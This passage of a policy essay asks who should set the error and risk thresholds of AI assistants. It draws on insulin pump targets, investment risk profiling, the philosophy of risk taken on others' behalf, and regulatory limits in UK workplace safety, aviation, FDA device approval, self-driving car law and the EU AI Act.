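People prone to dangerous lows may choose higher targets, which could skew these comparisons. Data on people who switched targets partly avoid this problem. Omnipod reports that 403 people with type 1 diabetes who moved from a target of 150 to 110 gained about 12 percentage points of time in range, or nearly three hours a day, and spent about three more minutes a day with low blood sugar. The company has an interest in the result, and people may have changed other habits at the same time.

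If a lower glucose target gives insulin pump users much more time in range and little extra time with low blood sugar, many of them are probably too cautious. *Real-World Evidence of Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Use* (2024) studied 69,902 users. Median time in range was 68.8% for people with an average target of 110 mg/dL, 61.3% at 120 and 53.6% at 130 to 150, and median time with low blood sugar was under 1.13% in every group. Yet Omnipod's records show that 53% of type 1 users who spent less than 70% of their time in range had an average target other than 110. Ware and colleagues think these choices depend partly on how patients and parents judge the dangers of high and low blood sugar, but they didn't ask anyone for their reasons. Some users may have been following a doctor's advice, and some may accept more hours of high blood sugar in return for not worrying about a low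 at night.

### Why the insulin setting works better

Even overcautious patients can use the control on these systems, probably mainly because they get frequent feedback. The sensor takes readings all day, so a patient who lowers the target can see within days how the change affected both kinds of error.

Feedback on the worst outcomes is much rarer. Ware and colleagues counted 11 episodes of severe low blood sugar in more than 500,000 days of use, or about one for every 125 years that a person uses the system. The true number may be higher because they collected these reports afterwards, but nobody could learn such a low rate from experience. Patients do see mild lows, which take up about half an hour of a typical day in the default band and give warning before a severe low. A driver on an aggressive profile gets no such regular measure of how close the car came to hitting someone.

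Patients also have help from clinicians. Omnipod 5 requires a prescription in the United States, and clinicians can review the sensor data with the patient and suggest a different target. The person who sets the target also usually bears the consequences, good or bad, though a parent chooses for a small child, and someone whose blood sugar drops while driving can hurt other people. By contrast, a driver who picks "Mad Max" arrives sooner while everyone else on the road shares the danger.

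### Risk questionnaires and the adviser behind them

Investors rarely choose a number for their risk level. A financial adviser or an automated investment service gives them a questionnaire about their goals, income, experience, how soon they need the money, and what they would do if their savings fell by, for example, 20%. Their score on it places them in a category such as "cautious" or "balanced", and the firm decides what mix of shares and bonds each category gets.

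The law makes investment firms responsible for matching their recommendations to the client. Under the European Union's MiFID II directive, a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must assess the client's knowledge, experience, financial situation and objectives, and recommend only what is suitable. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has since 2020 required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. The European rules treat a client's tolerance for risk and ability to bear losses as separate matters. A client who enjoys risk but will need the money for rent next year should get a safer portfolio than their taste for risk alone would suggest.

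The questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. In *Investor Risk Profiling*, a review for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, Klement (2015) concluded that they typically explain less than 15% of the variation in how much different investors hold in risky assets. Klement blames their reliance on hypothetical scenarios and on facts such as age and income. As described earlier, people's answers to risk quizzes are also unstable, which probably makes the predictions worse.

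The adviser who interprets a client's answers about risk may affect the portfolio more than the answers do. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied Canadian households that used financial advisers. Client characteristics, including stated risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, together explained about 12% of the variation in how much of a portfolio was in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to about 30%. The adviser still mattered after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between clients, which makes it less likely that clients had simply chosen advisers who think as they do. The best predictor of an adviser's recommendations was how the adviser invested their own money. Clients paid about 2.5% of their portfolio a year, some 1.5 percentage points more than for a life-cycle fund, which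 adjusts its mix of assets automatically as the investor ages.

Clients would have trouble telling whether their portfolio was too risky. One that loses 15% in a bad year may have been too risky or just unlucky, and most people save for retirement only once. A user who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" for an AI assistant is in a similar position, because the company decides what counts as low risk.

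### The conditions for a useful setting

User-set risk worked best where people quickly saw the results of their choice in a unit they understood, and where they bore most of the harm from a bad choice. It also helped that the default worked reasonably well for most users, that a regulator had cleared the range of settings, and that an expert could suggest changes. The three fields differ in too many ways for us to tell which of these conditions are essential. Expert help alone is not enough, since investors had it and still got portfolios that reflected their advisers.

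An assistant meets these conditions for some of its work. A user who gives it more freedom with calendar entries will see its mistakes within a week and be the person they inconvenience most. Wrong deletions are too rare for users to learn from, so the assistant would need to provide feedback like an insulin pump user's mild lows, such as a weekly list of files it nearly deleted and why it stopped. When it sends a contract to the wrong Anna, other people bear much of the harm, as they do when a car makes a rolling stop.

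A user could also try several settings before choosing one. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes an early trial of Omnipod 5 in which 36 children and adults spent three days at each of three fixed glucose targets, with remote safety monitoring, and then had five days to choose their own targets. An assistant's developer could do the same with purchases. The assistant would ask about every order for one week and only about orders above £20 the next, then show the user the errors and interruptions from both weeks while they choose a setting.

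## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

A user who has tried several settings may know exactly how often they want the assistant to check with them, but that doesn't show that the choice should be theirs. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers argued about who should decide how much risk is acceptable long before anyone sold AI agents, mostly using examples from power stations, waste dumps, medicine and cars.

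### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much risk people accept. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumed that society had found a rough balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so the death rates people already live with show what they accept. Starr estimated the risks and benefits of activities such as flying, driving and using electricity, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

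*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different curves. For voluntary activities, an activity with twice the benefit had about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities the figure was about 64 times, but that curve was based on only three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. The benefit estimates also depended on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

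Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control strongly affect whether people accept a risk. Starr also claimed less than some readers supposed. In a January 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, he wrote that his paper described past trade-offs and did not recommend any standard.

People's behaviour doesn't show what they knew or what else they could have done. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work. A developer who infers users' error tolerance from the prompts they approve repeats Starr's assumption that behaviour shows which risks people accept.

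### Asking people instead

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to judge the risks, benefits and acceptable risk levels of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, which contradicts the idea that existing death rates show what people accept. As Starr had supposed, they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, but they did not think that those activities were currently riskier.

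Their judgements also depended on more than the number of deaths, especially how much dread a risk inspires and how new or poorly understood it is. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online and found that the same two qualities mattered, with dread now having more influence. These participants thought motor vehicles should be five to eight times safer. They rated smoking as riskier than motor vehicles, yet thought its current risk was about acceptable.

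One explanation is that smokers choose their risk while drivers endanger other people, although the same participants wanted skiing, which is also a chosen risk, to be seven to 12 times safer. Some answers may be little more than guesses, since the study took about 90 minutes and people in the pilot found this part taxing.

### People accept options, not risks

Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants, as in the original study, that a risk is acceptable when more safety isn't worth what it would cost, but didn't tell them what that cost would be. This matters because people, strictly speaking, accept options rather than risks, according to *Acceptable Risk*, a 1981 book by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues. An option comes with benefits and costs as well as a risk, and people may refuse the same risk when a better option is available.

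Suppose someone spends an hour a day handling their own email and sends 0.5% of messages to the wrong person. They switch to an assistant that gets 1% wrong but needs only ten minutes of their time. They have accepted the assistant as a whole, which doesn't mean they find a 1% error rate acceptable in itself. If a rival assistant with a 0.2% error rate has the same price and takes the same time, they will probably find 1% unacceptable, although their attitude to risk hasn't changed. An employee whose company requires the assistant may use it without having accepted either the assistant or its error rate.

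Users can't give a right answer to "What error rate is acceptable?" if a settings page shows them nothing else. An agent with a 1% error rate could ask them four questions a day or forty, and they might or might not be able to undo its mistakes. They need to see everything that comes with an error rate before they can judge it well.

*Acceptable Risk* compares three ways to choose between options and finds none of them sufficient alone. All three have counterparts in AI agents:

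- **Professional judgement** leaves the choice to specialists, who draw on experience and the customs of their field. OpenAI's staff do this when they decide which actions count as "low-risk".
- **Formal analysis** calculates the best option from probabilities and values. Chow's rule is an example, and it can't work until someone puts a price on a lost file.
- **Reliance on precedent** takes the risks that society already tolerates as the standard for new ones, as Starr did. A developer might aim to match the error rate of a human secretary, but people may have put up with the secretary's errors only because they had no better option.

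### Experts and the public

If the public misjudges risks, perhaps experts should decide. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued for this in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples is a court case over the last stage of cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of soil there on 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million would have made it clean enough for 245 days, but no children played there because it was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of respected civil servants to spend such money where it would save more lives. A user who demands 99.99% reliability for calendar entries wastes effort in a similar way.

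In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for giving authority to experts who are insulated from politics and use cost-benefit analysis. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that public fears often express values. They argue that people, including experts, form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society. If so, letting experts correct the public would remove both the public's factual mistakes and its values from the law.

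Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that these cultural differences are themselves a product of limited rationality, because people pick up fears from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views as errors. But Kahan and colleagues concede that the expert analysis in Sunstein's plan might keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses.

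Part of the dispute goes away if we separate questions of fact from questions of value. How often an assistant sends a message to the wrong person is a question of fact, and a user who thinks it happens ten times as often as it does is mistaken. Whether one badly worded condolence letter is worse than ten wrong purchases is a question of value, which an expert can't answer from error logs. The hard cases involve both. Someone who refuses to let software read their private messages may overestimate the chance of a leak and also object to the reading itself, and correcting the estimate wouldn't remove the objection.

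Breyer and Sunstein want public officials with no stake in the outcome to decide, whereas an AI developer's experts work for a company with products to sell and lawsuits to avoid. If Sunstein is right that users misjudge risks, that is a reason to give the decision to an independent body, but not by itself a reason to give it to the developer.

### Can engineers choose a threshold neutrally?

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, gives the classic argument against treating an error threshold as a purely technical choice, as a developer might. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a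 batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Chow's rule expresses the same idea in numbers. An engineer who sets a 99% threshold treats a wrong action as 100 times as bad as a question, even if they never thought about it that way.

In 1956 another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. For an AI agent, this would mean the developer estimates the chance of error and someone else sets the threshold, much as KnowNo's designers intended. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that scientists who report a probability must still decide that the evidence for it is good enough.

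KnowNo shows that the problem arises in practice. Ren and colleagues let the user set the error tolerance, but they chose to accept a 1% chance that an unrepresentative calibration set would break the guarantee. Someone also had to decide what counted as a wrong action. Dividing the work as Jeffrey suggests leaves engineers with fewer value judgements, but it can't remove them all. Rudner's argument gives developers good reason to publish and defend these choices. It doesn't establish that users should make them, because some of the values at stake belong to other people.

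### Choosing on behalf of another person

Most of the arguments about power stations concern risks to a whole population, but an assistant acts for a particular user. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2023) reviews what philosophers have said about such cases. In one example, a treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years. An alternative has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, an average loss of 1.8 years. A patient could reasonably choose either, but it is less clear what a relative or doctor should choose for them.

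Thoma distinguishes three views, and the cautious user from earlier illustrates how they differ for an assistant. That user wants the assistant to ask about purchases unless it is 99.5% sure, but a 99% threshold would minimise the average loss.

- **Permissive:** whoever chooses may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. The developer may use 99% or 99.5%.
- **Required:** one attitude is correct when choosing for others, whatever the user's own. If that attitude is neutrality towards risk, the developer must use 99%.
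- **Deferential:** whoever chooses should adopt the user's attitude where they know it. The developer must use 99.5%.

Intuitions conflict here. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory of risk-weighted utility appeared earlier, thinks we believe we owe others deference. Another philosopher, Luc Bovens, finds it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would choose for themselves. People's behavior doesn't settle the matter. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which the decisions people made for others had little relation to their predictions of what those others would decide.

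Two main arguments support deferring to a person's own attitude to risk. The first is that this attitude helps determine which gambles are in their interest, so a gamble that suits one patient may be bad for another, even if both value each outcome the same. The second is that respecting autonomy requires choosing as the person would have chosen. The argument for the permissive view is that someone who chooses for another person has to answer for a bad result, and may not want it to happen while they are in charge. Thoma points out that if this responsibility lets decision-makers choose which attitude to apply, it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the person they act for but not bolder.

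Clatterbuck and colleagues give examples of how far this freedom extends in human professions. Doctors don't have to order every test an anxious patient wants. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help.

#### When nobody knows what the user wants

An assistant doesn't know a new user's attitude to risk. Buchak argues that in such cases we should apply the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She reasons that a reasonable person could fault us for being too bold, but not for being too cautious within those limits. If the two attitudes compared here marked the limits of what is reasonable, the assistant would start with a 99.5% threshold for purchases.

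Thoma notes that Buchak's original argument doesn't explain why people could complain about boldness but not about caution. Users of agents complain about both, although *Babysitting AI Agents* found more complaints about boldness. Buchak later offered another defence, which treats a risky choice as a question of fairness between the people the patient might become. A cautious choice protects the one who would be worst off. But that reasoning would also justify choosing cautiously for someone known to like risk, which Buchak doesn't want.

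Caution can also be the wrong policy for someone in a bad position. Thoma describes an argument by the philosopher Hecht that we may gamble on another person's behalf if the gamble gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. For an assistant, the cautious action isn't always obvious. If a job application is due at midnight and the user is asleep, waiting for approval means they will miss the deadline.

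Buchak's principle is therefore more useful as a guide to default settings than as a permanent policy. A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient about their attitude to risk, but an assistant can usually ask its user and should adjust its settings to the answer.

#### Would the user want to be copied?

Even if an assistant knows its user's attitude to risk, the user may not want it to act on that attitude. Thoma compares some attitudes to a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces. Someone who shops for you doesn't wrong you by taking the one on the right. An attitude to risk probably matters more than that, particularly if a person sees caution as part of who they are. But a cautious person might still want a bolder representative, as a shy person may want a lawyer who isn't shy.

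Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models that connect this question to what the agent is for. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to get good results, so developers set its attitude to risk or tightly limit it. Users keep control by choosing among products with published track records.

A table of investment portfolios from the US broker Charles Schwab shows how the tool model can work. From 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. The aggressive one would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers choose between clearly described options, but experts decide which options to offer, and none consists entirely of shares. An AI company could similarly offer three versions of its purchasing agent and state the errors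 and questions to expect from each.

Clatterbuck and colleagues list five compromises between full deference to the user and a single fixed attitude to risk. For example, a developer could have the agent copy the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, or set a default that moves only part of the way towards the user's attitude. The developer could also calibrate the agent to the typical attitude of the user's demographic group. This option is hard to defend as deference, because a cautious 25-year-old would get an agent suited to the typical 25-year-old.

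The choice of model also affects who is blamed. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two car crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla hit a truck while its driver was supposed to be supervising, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus, but the person inside had no such role, and Google accepted some responsibility. A company could therefore offer users a caution setting partly to shift responsibility to them. This is fair only if users can understand and control what they are taking responsibility for.

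### When the setting endangers someone else

Thoma mostly discusses choices that affect one person. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor considered a harder case, a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. They proposed letting the passenger decide in advance by turning a knob. In altruistic mode the car would favour people outside it, in egoistic mode its passengers, and in impartial mode it would give everyone equal weight. The manufacturer would only have to ensure that the car followed that choice.

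The proposal appeals to people who dislike leaving such decisions to programmers. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar compares a designer who settles a user's moral dilemma in advance to a doctor who chooses a treatment without asking the patient. The comparison works well when only the user is at risk, but less well for the car, which can also kill pedestrians.

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that letting people choose their own car's ethics setting would leave even those people worse off. They expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. To use invented figures, suppose that a car that protects its own passenger lowers that person's yearly risk of death by one in a million but raises the other driver's by three in a million, and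 that both drivers start at four in a million. If only one driver chooses such a car, that driver's risk falls to three in a million and the other's rises to seven. If both do, each faces a risk of six in a million.

| Yearly deaths per million | Other car minimises total deaths | Other car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimises total deaths** | You 4, other driver 4 | You 7, other driver 3 |
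| **Your car protects you** | You 3, other driver 7 | You 6, other driver 6 |

Whatever the other driver does, you are safer if your car puts your safety first. The other driver faces the same choice, so both of you choose that setting, and each driver's risk is six in a million. If both cars minimised total deaths instead, each driver's risk would be four in a million, so a law requiring every car to do that would make both drivers safer.

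The argument depends on the figures and on people's motives. If protecting the passenger prevented more harm than it caused others, there would be no dilemma. Some drivers might also choose the impartial mode because they think it is right. However, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. People were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to sacrifice passengers. If such a law kept many people in more dangerous human-driven cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

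The table doesn't include pedestrians. They bear the risk of other people's settings without having one of their own, so they would have grounds to object even if every driver were happy with individual settings.

### Email and shared money

The same incentives apply when the stakes are lower, as with assistants that send email. Suppose two colleagues each have an assistant. The owner of a cautious assistant spends 20 minutes a week answering its questions. A bold assistant asks nothing, but the other colleague spends 30 minutes a week fixing its mistakes. Each colleague saves 20 minutes by choosing the bold setting, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, each loses 30 minutes, compared with 20 if both choose the cautious setting. Their employer could help by setting one rule for both. If the mistakes took only ten minutes to fix, both colleagues would be better off with bold assistants,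 and no rule would be needed.

The problem is different when the harm falls on someone who gets nothing in return, like the pedestrian. Suppose a misdirected contract costs the user £20 in embarrassment and the client it names £5,000. If each question from the agent costs the user £0.50, a user who considers only their own losses will want a 97.5% threshold. Counting the client's losses as well raises it to 99.99%. The user could choose the lower threshold even if they understand percentages perfectly and judge their own interests correctly.

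Shared money causes a similar distortion. Suppose four housemates pay for groceries and bills from a joint account, and one of them is in charge of the assistant. A wrong purchase costs the household £50, so a 1% error tolerance is best for the group. But the housemate in charge pays only a quarter of each loss and answers all the questions, so will prefer a 4% tolerance. The other three pay the rest without having to answer any questions, so they would want the assistant to ask every time. A majority vote would replace a setting that is too loose with one that is too strict, unless the housemates also agreed to share the work of answering questions.

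Deferring to people's attitudes to risk can cause problems in a group, even when everyone agrees. Thoma describes a result by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat that we can illustrate with two housemates who love gambling. Their assistant can either give each of them £55 from the joint account or toss a coin and give one of them £100. Each might prefer the coin toss, although it is worth only £50 to each of them on average. But however the coin lands, they will have less money in total, divided less equally. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat think such conflicts give some support for sometimes applying a single attitude to risk, either neutral or cautious, to everyone in a group. They accept that a duty to defer to people's known attitudes might outweigh this. Two adults who understand the coin toss and still want it have a fair claim to it, but a third housemate who never agreed to the gamble could reasonably object.

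### Consent, and the charge of paternalism

Requiring an assistant to get consent from everyone it exposes to risk would be impractical. If everyone who might receive a misdirected email could veto the use of assistants, nobody could use one, and the same veto would rule out sending email by hand. Under a more workable test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Two colleagues with equally careful assistants can meet this test, since each tolerates occasional errors from the other's assistant and benefits from their own. Exposing the client in the contract example to risk may fail the test, unless the assistant also makes the service cheaper or faster for them.

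This helps to answer the complaint that limits on users' settings are paternalistic. On the account that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, paternalism means interfering with someone's autonomy without their consent because you think it will benefit them. A rule that stops a user from endangering a client's records is meant to protect the client, so it isn't paternalistic, although it could still be stricter than necessary. Developers who won't let users loosen the threshold for their own calendars, because they think users would regret it, are acting paternalistically and need a much better justification.

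Evidence that users choose badly only partly justifies taking the decision away from them. If someone misreads "99.9%", their choice of that setting is poor evidence that they accepted the risk, but the natural remedy is a clearer explanation. A confusing settings page is an odd reason to give the decision to the company that wrote it. Users can also keep their autonomy without making every choice. A person who says "use your judgement with anything under £20" has made a decision about risk, and an assistant that kept asking them about £5 purchases would be ignoring it.

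Companies can also say that they are only declining to take part, not overriding anyone, like an adviser who won't buy cryptocurrency for a client. This defence is stronger when users can easily go elsewhere. The client can find another adviser, but if a few companies supply nearly all capable agents and all of them refuse the same thing, users have almost as little choice as if the law forbade it.

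## Who sets tolerable risk in regulated industries and AI law?

Governments have long limited the risks that factories, aircraft, medical devices and cars may create. The people at risk rarely choose these limits, and companies usually have to prove that they meet them. European AI law also requires this proof from companies, but it lets them choose most of the limits themselves.

| Regime | Who sets the limit | The limit | Who has to prove compliance | What individuals decide |
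|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK workplaces | The safety regulator, under an Act of Parliament | 1 in 1,000 deaths a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, with further reduction where reasonably practicable | The employer | Whether to take the job |
| Airliners | Aviation regulators | About one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, for each type of failure | The manufacturer | Whether to fly |
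| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration | Benefits must outweigh risks | The manufacturer | Whether to have the device |
| UK self-driving cars | Ministers, under an Act of Parliament | At least the safety of careful and competent human drivers | The company behind the car | Whether to use it |
| EU high-risk AI | Mostly the AI's provider | "Acceptable" residual risk | The provider | Very little |
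| The most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU | The provider | Its own risk tiers | The provider | Nothing |

### Britain's tolerability framework

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work. In 1987, a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE first wrote them for nuclear power and later extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

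The framework has three bands. HSE normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that this typically means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In two extreme examples from HSE's guidance, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

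ALARP resembles Chow's rule with extra weight on safety. At the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that a company might have to take a precaution even if it cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, or ten times for high risks to the public. For the misdirected contract described earlier, Chow's rule gave an error tolerance of about 0.01%. With a factor of ten, the assistant could act without asking only if the chance of error was below 0.001%.

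If HSE prosecutes an employer for not doing enough, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A worker can't release the employer from this duty by agreeing to take a bigger risk. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARP vague and say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

Setting the limits involves judgement. HSE was among the regulators that used Starr's method of looking at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Many regulators have since copied one another, and 1 in a million a year is now a common limit for the risk to one person. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations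 and tunnels in Switzerland.

Some regulators also set disproportionately strict limits on large disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The larger accident must be 100 times as rare, although it kills only ten times as many people. Minimising expected deaths would not require this. The rule reflects the same preference as that of a cautious user who wants extra protection against the worst outcomes, but a public body has chosen it for everyone.

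### One in a billion flight hours

US regulators say an airliner failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance on the same rule explains where the number came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of one such accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

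The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, and the whole aircraft may fail about 100 times as often. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, according to the guidance. A developer who sets a separate error tolerance for each kind of action also has to add them up. Koessler and colleagues describe a rule for US rocket launches that limited each of three kinds of risk to 30 in a million. The regulator replaced it with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same but let companies decide how to divide it.

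Less serious failures have looser limits, up to about one in 1,000 flight hours for minor ones. The severity category determines how much error the regulator will tolerate, and the manufacturer proposes the category. Boeing didn't classify an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's automatic trim system as catastrophic in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly. After the system activated wrongly, one aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it treats an action as low-risk because the user will check it first.

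Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours through test flights. To show it with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

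This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Aviation standards therefore require evidence that developers specified, reviewed and tested software as rigorously as its potential harm warrants. They don't require a failure probability for it. An AI agent's errors are also software errors, so even a regulator comfortable with tiny probabilities might not accept a developer's claim of 99.9999% reliability.

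### Letting patients' choices inform the limit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and has let patients' judgements influence how much risk it allows. In *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) surveyed 540 US adults with obesity about weight-loss devices.

The survey was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between made-up products instead of naming an acceptable risk. The devices differed in features such as the amount of weight loss, how long it would last, the possible side effects and the risk of dying from the device. Choosing a device with a higher risk of death and a larger weight loss shows something about how a person trades one against the other. A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers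 a device's appeal.

In an invented example, losing an extra 10% of body weight adds 3 points of appeal, and each 0.1 percentage points of mortality risk subtracts 2. The *maximum acceptable risk* for that extra weight loss is then 0.15 percentage points of added mortality risk. The same calculation in reverse gives the smallest benefit that would justify a given risk. Ho and colleagues built a tool that does both, and estimated that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of death to lose about 10% of body weight for five years.

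The FDA said it considered the survey when it approved the Maestro system in January 2015. The device is an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. It had missed a main target in its trial, which was for treated patients to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group. They lost 8.5 points more. The survey showed that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it offered. The FDA also relied on longer-term results and on an expert panel's view that the benefits outweighed the risks for suitable patients, so the survey may not have changed the outcome.

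Differences between patients mattered here as much as the average. If the FDA had based its limit on the typical patient, it might have denied the device to people who would gladly accept the risk. More cautious patients can decline an approved device. A regulator can't reason this way about a self-driving car or an assistant that emails other people, because bystanders can't decline the risk that someone else's choice exposes them to.

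Patients don't have to state a percentage, but they still have to understand the percentages in the descriptions. Combining hundreds of answers cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. If most respondents give a 0.01% chance of death more weight than it deserves, the maximum acceptable risk will come out too low. The choices are also hypothetical. The FDA can allow for these problems because the survey is only one part of its evidence. Submitting such studies is optional, and companies must still show what the device does.

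### As safe as a careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a qualitative safety standard for self-driving cars. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that these cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer overall. They must consult businesses, road users and safety groups, and put the statement before Parliament. The government says it aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

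"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than "average", because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. It may still be lower than the public wants. In the experiment by Shariff and colleagues, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers. Whether the legal standard is higher or lower than that depends on how many drivers are careful and competent.

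A company must apply for authorisation and take responsibility for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for most offences that result from its driving, but they keep a few duties, such as taking over when the car issues a proper takeover request. The car must also drive legally, with an "acceptably low" risk of traffic offences, so a profile that deliberately rolled through stop signs, like the one Tesla had to recall, would have little chance of approval.

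United Nations Regulation No. 157 expresses a similar standard in numbers for some situations. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires them not to cause any collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what was preventable when another vehicle cuts in, it describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver would have avoided the crash, the system should too.

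UN negotiators have also written broader rules for automated driving systems. The version their working party endorsed in January 2026 relies mainly on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety and on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is safe enough. This approach suits the many situations that have no formula, but it leaves more to the judgement of the manufacturer and the approving authority. Neither set of rules requires anyone to ask passengers how much risk they want.

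### "Judged to be acceptable" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including many that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. An assistant that handles its owner's email and shopping would not normally count as high-risk, but the same software probably would if an employer used it to filter job applications.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, contains the main rule on risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it has to choose them before testing. The law doesn't set these metrics and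 thresholds or specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The draft technical standard from the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), does not fill the gap. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider therefore sets the limit, tests its own system against it and in most cases certifies the result.

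Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) foresaw much of this problem in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, which criticised the Commission's first draft for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". A company can always add another precaution, and the draft gave it no principled way to decide when to stop.

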